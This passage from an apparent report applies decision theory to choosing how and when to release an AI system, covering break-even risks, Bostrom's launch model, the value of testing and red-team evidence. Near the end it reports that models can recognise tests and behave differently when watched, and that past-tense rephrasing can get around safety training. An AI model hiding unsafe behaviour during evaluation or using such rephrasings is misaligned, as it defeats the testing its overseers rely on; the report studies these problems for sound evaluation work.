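An option is maximal if no single rival beats it under every assumption. Denœux credits this criterion to Peter Walley. An option is E-admissible if it is the best option under at least one assumption. This criterion goes back to Isaac Levi, and *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) describes it as often favoured. Every E-admissible option is maximal, but half access is maximal without being E-admissible. Troffaes notes that the two criteria always agree when there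 are only two options, so a board that considers only release and delay will get the same result from either.

There is a good argument for dropping half access. It has the same expected utility as a fair coin toss between general access and delay. Since limited access is never worse than delay in this range, a coin toss between general and limited access is at least as good as half access at every x. A board could get the same expected utility as this second coin toss by opening the system to half its users and offering vetted access to the other half, if benefits and harms divide in proportion.

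Troffaes gives a similar example in which someone bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens. At each chance in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff, but no single bet does so across the whole range. Choosing at random between two of the others, with chances of 20% and 80%, pays 2.40 on average whether the coin lands heads or tails.

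Salo and Hämäläinen object that recommending only options that could be best will exclude some that do reasonably well under all assumptions. Someone who wants to avoid a large mistake may prefer one of these. Half access would be a poor choice for that purpose, because it can fall short of the best option by as much as 1.5, while limited access never falls short by more than 0.42.

### Comparing options under the same assumptions

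To find out whether one option beats another, the developer should calculate the difference between their utilities under each assumption and check whether its sign ever changes. One option can be better under every assumption even when the two ranges of utilities overlap. With a benefit of 1 in both cases, monitored general access ranges from −3 to 0.8 and unmonitored access from −3.8 to 0.76, so the ranges overlap almost completely. But the low end of each range assumes an expected harm, x, of 4, and the high end assumes an x of 0.2. Because x has only one true value, the options should be compared at the same x, and monitored access is better by 0.2x at every value.

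The test that decision theorists call interval dominance compares the options' separate score ranges and removes an option only if its best score is below another's worst. In Troffaes's example, it keeps a bet that pays 4.10 on heads and loses 0.30 on tails, although a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails is better at every probability of heads in the range. After Denœux discards the dominated stock in his investment example and adds partial information about the three scenarios, interval dominance removes none of the remaining four options, while comparing the differences in score between options removes two.

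Interval dominance never removes an option that should stay, so analysts can use it as a quick first step. Troffaes counts 2n calculations for n options, compared with n² − n for the pairwise differences. For the 1,022 treatment plans in the thrombosis problem, that would be 2,044 calculations instead of more than a million, but for four release options it would be 8 instead of 12. A developer with so few options has little reason to use interval dominance.

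The developer must also use the same value for both options when an uncertain input affects both, and must vary any input that affects only one. The conclusion that limited access dominates delay assumes that a failure does exactly a tenth as much harm in the vetted group as it would under general access. If it could do a fifth as much, limited access could be worth 0.4 − 0.2x, and delay would be better whenever x is above 2.

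### How often dominance settles a release choice

In the running example, dominance removes delay and unmonitored access, at least on the original scores, and E-admissibility removes half access. Of the two remaining options, general access is better when expected harm, x, is below about 0.67, and limited access is better above that. Neither dominates the other over the board's wide range of 0.2 to 4. Dominance could settle the choice if the board agreed on a narrower range. On the original scores, general access would dominate every other option if x were at most 0.6, and limited access would if x were between 0.7 and 4.

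Similar results are likely for most releases, because giving more people access to a system usually brings more benefit and more harm. The wider option dominates the narrower one only if the extra benefit outweighs the extra harm under every assumption. Dominance is much better at removing badly designed versions of an option, such as general access without monitoring when monitoring would not reduce the benefit to users. Salo and Hämäläinen similarly conclude from applied studies that dominance is unlikely to identify the best option if preferences remain very incomplete.

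## Finding the probability at which the choice changes

After ruling out dominated options, the developer in the running example is left with general access and limited access, which are equally good when expected harm, x, is about 0.67. The value of an input at which two options are equally good is called its break-even value. A developer that knows this value doesn't need an exact estimate of x, because it only has to judge whether x is higher or lower.

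### Deriving the break-even probability

Suppose the developer is comparing release with waiting, and the protections will either hold or fail. If they hold, release is better than waiting by an amount G. If they fail, waiting is better than release by an amount L. If the probability of failure is p, release is better on average by

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is zero when

p = G / (G + L).

The developer should release if p is below this value and wait if p is above it. In the earlier example, a safe release has a utility of 1, waiting 0.9 and a failed release 0, so G is 0.1, L is 0.9 and the break-even probability is 10%.

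The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of L to G. It is 1 in 10 if L is 9 times G, 1 in 100 if L is 99 times G, and 1 in 1,000 if L is 999 times G. A board that can't put a number on how bad a catastrophe would be may still be confident that it would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless delay, which is enough to rule out release if the chance of failure is 1% or more. When L is much larger than G, the break-even probability is roughly inversely proportional to L, so underestimating L by a factor of three makes the break-even probability about three times too high.

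### Break-even points in the running example

With the running example's scores, general access beats limited access by G = 0.6 if the protections hold and loses to it by L = 0.9H − 0.6 if they fail. The break-even probability of failure is G / (G + L) = 0.6 / (0.9H), or about 0.67 / H. Since x = pH, the choice changes when x is about 0.67.

The same steps give the probability above which the developer should delay instead of offering even limited access. For limited access compared with delay, G is 0.4 and L is 0.1H − 0.4, so the break-even probability is 4 / H, and delay is better when x is above 4.

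General access and delay are both worth 0 when x is 1, but limited access is worth 0.3 there, so the tie doesn't affect the choice. A board that had left limited access off its list would switch from general access straight to delay at x = 1. With limited access on the list, it should switch from general to limited access at x = 0.67, and from limited access to delay at x = 4.

| H | General access is best if p is below | Limited access is best if p is between | Delay is best if p is above |
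|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 3.3% and 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 1.3% and 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.67% | 0.67% and 4% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.33% | 0.33% and 2% | 2% |

If H is 100, limited access is best throughout the board's range for p, which is 1% to 2%. If H is 50, the best choice depends on whether p is above or below 1.3%.

The board can also fix p and solve for H. The break-even harm is 33 at a 2% chance of failure and 67 at 1%. If p is between 1% and 2%, general access is therefore better when H is below 33, and limited access is better when H is above 67. By the earlier conversion, these figures are equivalent to about 17,000 and 33,000 deaths. Members who disagree about whether a failure would be 20 or 200 times as bad as the benefit is good can instead discuss whether H is below 33, above 67 or in between.

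Any other uncertain input also has a break-even value. For example, the score of 0.4 for limited access is a guess about how much of the benefit goes to the vetted group. For limited access to be the better option, its score would have to be above 0.55 if x is 0.5, and above 0.82 if x is 0.2. A score above 0.82 is hard to believe for a small group of users.

### When a break-even value settles the choice

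A break-even value settles the choice only if the whole plausible range lies on one side of it. In the running example, the break-even probability for giving up general access ranges from 0.33% to 3.3% depending on H, and the board's estimate of 1% to 2% falls within that range, so the choice isn't settled. If the board could agree that H is at least 70, the break-even probability would be at most 0.95%, below every value of p the board considers plausible. The board could then rule out general access without agreeing on p.

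Near the break-even point, the options are almost equally good, so a wrong choice makes little difference. At x = 0.8, a developer that wrongly chose general access would lose only 0.12 compared with limited access, but at x = 4 it would lose 3. The choice is difficult when the range is so wide that it includes both large losses from general access and worthwhile gains.

A board can still reach a decision if it is willing to weight the possibilities. The expected utility of each option falls in a straight line as x rises, so only the average x matters. Suppose the board thinks that x is either 0.2 or 4. General access is then the best option only if the board gives the higher figure less than a 12% weight, because above that the average exceeds 0.67. This 12% is another break-even point, and the board may find it easier to say whether its confidence in the higher figure is below 12% than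 to answer a question about p. The board does have to supply the weights itself, because a range doesn't include them.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this calculation in 1975 for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Treatment brings a net benefit B if the patient has the disease and a net harm C if not. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above C / (B + C), which they called the treatment threshold. For example, suppose a drug cuts the chance of death from 20% to 5% in people with the disease but kills 1% of the healthy people who take it. B is 15 percentage points, C is 1, and the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. The doctor should therefore prescribe the drug even to some patients who are much more likely to be healthy than ill.

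The direction reverses for an AI release, where a high probability of the bad state is a reason to hold back, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. The medical case is easier because trials can measure both B and C in deaths per hundred patients, and doctors see many patients with similar symptoms and can learn how often the disease is present.

Patients value outcomes differently, so a single threshold for everyone may be wrong. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed decision curves as a way to judge a diagnostic test or prediction model without eliciting anyone's full utilities. They used the fact that a person's threshold already reveals how that person weighs the two kinds of error. Someone who would want a biopsy if the chance of cancer were above 10%, but not below, must think that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy. Writing t for the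 threshold, the net benefit of a test is

(share of people correctly flagged) − (share wrongly flagged) × t / (1 − t).

The analyst calculates this for a range of thresholds, plots the results as a curve, and compares it with the curves for treating everyone and treating nobody.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 men have a cancer and a blood test flags 400 men, 180 of whom have it. At a threshold of 10%, giving the flagged men a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.18 − 0.22 / 9, or about 0.156. Giving everyone a biopsy has a net benefit of 0.2 − 0.8 / 9, or about 0.111, and giving nobody a biopsy has a net benefit of zero. The test is the best option at every threshold between 3.3% and 45%. Below 3.3% it is better to biopsy all the men, because the test misses 20 cancers, and above 45% it is better to biopsy none of them. A clinic whose patients all have thresholds between 5% and 30% can therefore adopt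 the test without asking them for exact figures.

A developer could judge its misuse monitoring in the same way. Closing an innocent customer's account is like an unnecessary biopsy, and leaving a dangerous account open is like missing a cancer. The developer would need a large sample of accounts that investigators had sorted into dangerous and harmless. It has no comparable sample of releases, so decision curves can help it choose a filter but not decide whether to release the system.

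### Break-even analysis in US rulemaking

Regulators often know what a rule will cost but not how much harm it will prevent. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, explains that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993. The Office of Management and Budget oversees these assessments and publishes guidance on them, known as Circular A-4. The 2003 edition recommends break-even analysis for benefits that an agency can't quantify. The agency works out how small those benefits could be before the costs of the rule outweighed them.

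Suppose a security rule would cost $100 million a year and a successful attack would cost $5 billion. The rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of an attack by 2 percentage points. That threshold can be enough to reject the rule. If the chance of an attack without the rule is only 1% a year, even stopping every attack would save less than the rule costs. Approving the rule is harder to justify, because the agency has to argue that a 2-point cut is realistic, and it may have little evidence about rare events.

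The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 is back in use. OMB issued a new edition in November 2023 and stated in a notice that it replaced the edition of 17 September 2003. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in early 2025 and reinstated the old one. No later edition appears to have replaced it by October 2026.

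A US agency could use the same method to justify making the developer in the running example wait six months. If six months of general access is worth $5 billion, a harm score of 100 corresponds to $500 billion. A compulsory delay would then pay for itself, compared with general access, if the chance of a failure during those months were above 1%. A rule requiring limited access instead would cost $3 billion in lost benefits and prevent 90% of the harm, so it would pay for itself if the chance were above 0.67%. As with the board's own choice, an agency that considered only a compulsory delay would miss the cheaper rule.

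### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most extreme break-even figure in the literature on AI release in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper is about AI far more capable than people, though he chooses not to define superintelligence precisely. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it adds many years of life.

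In Bostrom's first model, humanity can launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. He considers only people alive now and measures outcomes by their remaining life expectancy. Without superintelligence, he assumes they would live another 40 years on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If a launch goes well, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies immediately.

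Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if x is below about 97%. In the earlier formula, G is 1,360 years and L is 40 years, so the break-even probability is 1,360 / 1,400.

Bostrom's general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the value of a year of life in each case. When the death rate is constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate. People can therefore expect q₀ / m₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and q₁ / m₁ after a successful one. Launching is better if

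x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The table shows the break-even risk that Bostrom calculates for two lifespans and three levels of quality.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If a successful launch adds only 20 years and quality of life stays the same, G is 20 years, L is still 40, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends on medicine that would multiply people's remaining lives by 35. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted to an online forum, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

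The break-even risk also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. Several of Bostrom's later calculations discount future life by 3% a year. With a constant death rate m, the discounted value of remaining life is 1 / (m + 0.03), so a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18 years and one of 1,400 years as about 33. This lowers the break-even risk to 44%.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although it would leave their expected remaining years unchanged. He uses an estimate from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Without discounting, this estimate lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%.

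### What the 97% figure leaves out

The largest omission is future generations. Suppose that the lives of people not yet born are worth F years for each person alive today, and that a failed launch would prevent all of them. Launching is better only if x is below 1,360 / (1,400 + F). If humanity would otherwise continue for 10,000 years at its present size, F is about 10,000 and the break-even risk is 12%. If it would continue for a million years, the break-even risk is 0.14%. The weight given to these people matters as much as their number. If a government gave them a hundredth of the weight of people alive now, the break-even risk for the 10,000-year future would be 91%.

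Bostrom acknowledges this omission and says he will leave an analysis that includes future people for later work. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first. Bostrom has defended the choice in an online discussion of the paper. He doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete ethical view, but thinks it could be part of a sensible one, and he argues that governments in practice give little weight to people in the distant future. That may be true of public spending, but it doesn't follow that governments or voters would be indifferent to human extinction as long as people alive had gained on average.

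The same formula covers outcomes worse than death. If a failed launch led to suffering as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, F would be 1,400 and the break-even risk would be 49%.

An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose only a tenth of people received the new medicine and the rest lived 40 more years as before. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. But the nine-tenths who gained nothing would be worse off at any risk above zero. Even if everyone gained equally, people would have different break-even points. If a successful launch added 20 years to each life, someone with 10 years left would gain from it at any risk below 67%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only at risks below 25%. Bostrom similarly says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than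 people who are young and comfortable.

Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the risk could be taken more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people in exchange for long lives for the rest. Most people would regard the second as mass murder, and anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because the second would leave some people to rebuild.

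People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom considers grandparents who might want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and replies that young people might want to hurry for the sake of their parents, so the two roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this still covers only people who are alive now. He predicts that ordinary people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and think the question absurd. He cites no survey, and answers would probably change with the question's wording, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. His argument about consent doesn't depend on this prediction. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. That condition concerns who makes the decision, so no value of x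 satisfies it.

Bostrom writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has since told critics that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. It is meant to show only that, under the stated assumptions, launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk. He built the later models partly because this one ignores distribution and the falling value of extra years. His distinction is correct and applies to every break-even value in this section, since a risk below the break-even point makes one option better than another only on the scores used in the calculation. But Bostrom is partly to blame for the misreading, because his own tables have the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

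The calculation also compares launching only with never launching. A launch that is better than never launching may still be much worse than one a few years later, and in Bostrom's later models, where people can choose the date, a delay is often the better choice.

For people who accept the comparison, which of these disagreements they need to resolve depends on their estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% is below the break-even point in every version that averages over existing people, even the one with a gain of only 20 years, so their choice depends mainly on how much weight to give future generations. Someone who puts it at 60% also has to decide whether to believe the 1,400-year figure and whether to discount those years.

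## Deciding whether to wait for more test results

The developer in the running example can test the protections further before choosing, but it would have to pay for the testing and give up any benefits it would have gained while it waits. The value of the test results, which decision analysts call the value of information, is the expected utility of choosing after the test minus the expected utility of choosing now. This value is zero if the developer would make the same choice whatever the results.

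### The most that any test can be worth

Suppose the chance of safeguard failure, p, is 2% and the harm score, H, is 100. General access is then worth −1, limited access 0.2 and delay 0, so the developer would choose limited access. Now suppose a perfect test could show before release whether the safeguards will hold. In 98% of cases they will, and the developer would choose general access, worth 1. In the other 2% it would choose delay, worth 0, because even limited access would be worth 0.4 − 10 = −9.6. Its expected utility with the test is 0.98, which is 0.78 more than without it.

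A real test can't be worth more than a perfect one, so 0.78 units is an upper limit on the value of any test. *Value of Information* (2017) credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with defining this quantity in 1961. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a similar limit as a stopping rule, under which the tester should stop buying test data once the next piece costs as much as perfect information would be worth. A developer could therefore turn down testing that costs 0.8 units without asking how good the test is.

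*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) cautions that the most someone would pay for information generally differs from the gain in expected utility. The running example avoids this complication by stating costs in utility, so they can be subtracted directly.

The limit depends on estimates that the board disputes.

| p | H | Best option now | Its utility | Utility with a perfect test | Most a test can be worth |
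|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | General access | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 20 | General access | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 200 | Limited access | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 2% | 200 | Limited access or delay | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) recommends reporting such a range when the evidence does not support a single set of probabilities. But the range doesn't determine what information is worth to a particular board, because that depends on how the board chooses under uncertainty. A cautious board that judges each option by its lowest expected utility would score its present choice at 0 and a choice after a perfect test at 0.98, so it would value the test at 0.98, the top of the range. Iskandar shows that in other problems the cautious rule gives a value above the whole range.

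### Choosing what to test

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of learning everything, the value of learning one input, and the value of a particular study. Suppose p is 2% and the board thinks H is equally likely to be 20 or 200. Without more information, limited access is the best option, at 0.18. If the board could learn H, it would choose general access when H is 20, for 0.6, and get 0 when H is 200. That averages 0.3, so learning H is worth 0.12. Learning whether the protections will hold is worth 0.80. The developer should therefore pay for tests of the protections before it commissions a study of how bad a failure would be.

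If H is 100, the board gains nothing by finding out whether p is 1% or 2%, because limited access is the best option either way.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose p is 2%, H is 100, and the developer hires experts to attack the system. Their attack would succeed against 90% of systems whose protections will fail and 10% of systems whose protections will hold. If the attack fails, p drops to 0.23% and the developer should choose general access. If it succeeds, p rises to 15.5% and the developer should delay. This campaign is worth 0.48. A weaker campaign, which succeeds against 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, would move p to 1.75% or 2.97%. Limited access is best at both figures, so the weaker campaign is worth nothing because its result would not change the decision.

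Jackson and colleagues' rule is that a study is worth running if its expected value exceeds its cost, and here the time it takes counts too. If benefits and harms build up evenly over the six months, a three-month expert campaign is worth 0.24 rather than 0.48 when the developer offers limited access during testing, and 0.14 when it allows no outside access. These figures leave out any improvement the developer makes to the protections while it waits.

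### From a loss ratio to an amount of evidence

A developer also needs to know how good a test result must be to justify release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint on tests in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, derives this threshold from the loss ratio. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. It equals L / G in the break-even formula, so the developer should release if the odds that the system is unsafe (the chance that it is unsafe divided by the chance that it is safe) are no more than 1 / (loss ratio).

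By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its chance if the system is safe. The test result therefore justifies release if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the test result must have a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or less, which means it shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of at least 100.

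How many test prompts this takes depends on the harm rate, the share of prompts to which an unsafe model gives a harmful answer. The harm rate is separate from p. A developer may think there is only a 2% chance that its model is unsafe, and also think that an unsafe model would misbehave on just one prompt in 10,000. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is u, the likelihood ratio for n prompts without a single harmful answer is

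[(1 − u) / (1 − u/2)]ⁿ.

The second column of the table gives the number of clean prompts needed for a factor of 100. The third column applies the same formula to the running example, with p at 2% and H at 100. The loss ratio for general against limited access is 89.4 / 0.6 = 149, which is higher than Kaur's. But the prior odds are 1 to 49, while Kaur's are even, so a factor of about 3 is enough.

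| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Prompts for a factor of 100 | Prompts for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 221 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,223 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 22,241 |

The eight published test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. They can provide substantial evidence about harms that an unsafe model commits once in a hundred prompts, but very little about rarer ones. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds that the model is safe by a factor of about 14 if an unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 100, but by only 1.3 if it is 1 in 1,000. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot shift the odds a hundredfold if that rate is below about 9 in 100,000.

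A developer shouldn't insist on a test with no harmful answers. Kaur assumes that if an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 100, an acceptable one does so on 1 in 200. An acceptable model would then get through 915 prompts without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. Counting the harmful answers is better. Kaur calculates that one harmful answer in 520 prompts is still evidence of safety at these rates, since an unsafe model would be expected to give about five. A typical acceptable model would need about 3,000 prompts, with around 15 harmful answers among them, to shift the odds a hundredfold in its favor.

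### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

A trial provides more evidence when safe and unsafe models respond to it more differently. The expert campaign above, which uses illustrative rates from Kaur's preprint, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Three failures in a row multiply them by 729, and a safe model has a 73% chance of withstanding all three campaigns. With a passive set of prompts that has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to match the evidence from one failed campaign.

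In the running example, with p at 2% and H at 100, one sharp campaign is worth 0.48 units of utility. A test of 915 prompts, scored by counting harmful answers, is worth about 0.31 if the harm rate is 1 in 100 and about 0.01 if it is 1 in 1,000.

A campaign can have a high success rate without being sharp. If the experts can break 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 7.6, less than one failure of the sharp campaign would. Companies usually report only how often attacks succeed, which is not enough to tell whether a campaign is sharp. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a developer has to run the campaign on a model it knows to be unsafe. The success rate against safe models is harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be safe.

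### When the assumptions fail

These calculations treat every trial as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between answers, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of prompts by 3.4, so 915 prompts count as about 270. Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. Results are also hard to interpret when testers sample several responses per prompt but report only how many prompts produced a harmful one. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and Kaur points out that readers can't use the published figures to calculate the share of harmful responses,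 which is what users would experience.

Comparing only two harm rates, one for unsafe models and half that rate for acceptable ones, is also a simplification. If a developer plans for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 and the true unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, 915 clean answers shift the odds by a factor of 1.6 instead of 100. Attackers may also use requests unlike any in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

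An attacker who sends 10,000 requests to a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For tasks with several steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) shows that the risk depends on how much progress the AI loses when an attempt fails. Suppose testers start an AI agent at each of four stages of a dangerous task, and it fails ten times out of ten at every stage. If each failure in real use would send it back to the beginning, the testers can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempted steps. If it would keep its progress, they can make that claim for only 10 attempted steps. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the testers' starting points, which the test doesn't check.

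The most serious problem is a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result doesn't show whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence in both directions. In one study, reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

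Suppose half of all unsafe models recognise every test and behave well throughout. One clean expert campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.6, instead of 9. Further clean campaigns don't help. After three, the combined factor is about 1.5. Even a safe model would set off an occasional false alarm, so an unbroken clean record begins to suggest concealment. General access in the running example requires a factor of 3, so no number of clean campaigns would justify it. The developer would have to make its tests harder to recognise, or look for evidence other than the model's behaviour.

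### How much testing is proportionate

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires regulators to act proportionately. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains what this means when a regulator demands an evaluation. The evaluation must be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning that no cheaper or less intrusive evaluation would be equally effective. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

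One proposal is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. Take the risk that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, a cheap test, gives the model the code where flaws have been planted. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so testing can stop. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because real attackers don't get the same help, so the regulator could then ask for BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

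Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work for the European Commission but write in a personal capacity, say there is still no scientific method for weighing information against burden. The value of information is a reasonable candidate for that method when the regulator can supply rough utilities. It is a stricter test than suitability and necessity, because even a rigorous study that uses the least burdensome method has no value for a decision it can't change. The same study could inform decisions about later models, however, and the calculation should include that benefit.

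Light testing may be enough for a smaller release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a firm that can afford only light testing should get a narrower authorisation, which can widen as evidence accumulates. In the running example, that would mean starting with limited access.

### Findings that arrive faster than anyone acts on them

Informative tests are wasted if nobody acts on the results. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove this for a firm that has already deployed an AI agent. If the firm can't make repairs, or sets its repair schedule in advance, evaluation has no value, and it is a net loss once its costs are counted. They also studied an AI system that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks, between March and August 2026. Over those five months the firm changed the system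 in use only three times. Critical failures rose for several weeks after the first change before they began to fall.

Zhang and Esposito think that repairs, rather than a lack of information, were probably the bottleneck, though a policy of bundling changes into a few large updates would produce the same pattern. The firm's records don't show that any finding prompted a repair. The paper covers one firm and has no comparison group, so it can't show what the evaluations were worth.

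Test results also go out of date. The system's measured reliability shifted even between recorded updates, and Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as the one from its biggest update had occurred. This estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. A developer that tests a hosted model in January and decides in April may therefore be relying on outdated results, particularly if it has since updated the model or its filters.

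One remedy is for the developer to decide before each test what it will do with the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state which results would trigger which actions, such as blocking a launch or adding monitoring. *From More to Better* (2026) warns that each extra evaluation makes the whole set harder to interpret, and argues that each should have a clear role in a decision. A test can have such a role without being able to block the launch, for example by helping engineers find a bug. In the running example, the developer could write down in advance that it will choose general access if the expert campaign fails and delay if it succeeds. If it would choose limited access in both cases, it can cancel the campaign.

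## Deciding how long to delay, and when release cannot be undone

A developer can learn from testing how safe its system is, and a delay can also give it time to make the system safer. How long to wait depends on how fast the safety work reduces the risk and on what people lose in the meantime.

### What a six-month delay has to achieve

Suppose the developer plans for two six-month periods and chooses between general access now and general access after six months of safety work. The system may fail at release, and a failure does harm H, measured in units of one period's benefit. Releasing now brings two periods of benefit and is worth 2 − pH, where p is the chance of failure without the safety work. Releasing later brings one period of benefit and is worth 1 − qH, where q is the chance of failure after the work. Delay is better if (p − q) × H is more than 1, so the work has to cut the chance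 of failure by more than 1/H.

| H | Cut in the chance of failure that justifies six months' delay |
|---|---|
| 20 | more than 5 points |
| 50 | more than 2 points |
| 100 | more than 1 point |
| 200 | more than 0.5 points |

The board in the running example thinks p is between 1% and 2%. If H is 20, safety work can't justify the delay, because it would have to cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which is more than the whole risk. If H is 200, the work has to remove half of a 1% risk or a quarter of a 2% risk. In general, it has to remove a share 1/x of the risk, where x = pH is the expected harm, so delay can't have a net benefit when x is 1 or less.

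The same rule applies to each further delay if the benefits of those months are lost for good. Suppose H is 100, each six-month delay loses benefits worth 1, and the chance of failure starts at 4% and halves with every six months of work. The first delay removes 2 percentage points of risk, which is worth 2, or twice the benefits lost. The second removes 1 point and breaks even. The third removes half a point, which is worth less than the benefits lost.

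Waiting can also lose less than a full period's benefit. With p at 2% and H at 100, limited access during the safety work is worth 0.2, so the delay loses 0.8, and cutting p by 0.8 percentage points is enough to justify it. If customers would use the system for five years whenever it came out, a six-month delay only postpones the benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that reduces their value by about 0.14, and cutting p by 0.14 points would justify the delay.

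### RAND's study of self-driving cars

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US research organisation RAND, estimated the harm of waiting for self-driving cars to be nearly perfect. It compared letting companies sell the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of the miles driven in the United States after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars then reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, which is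 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

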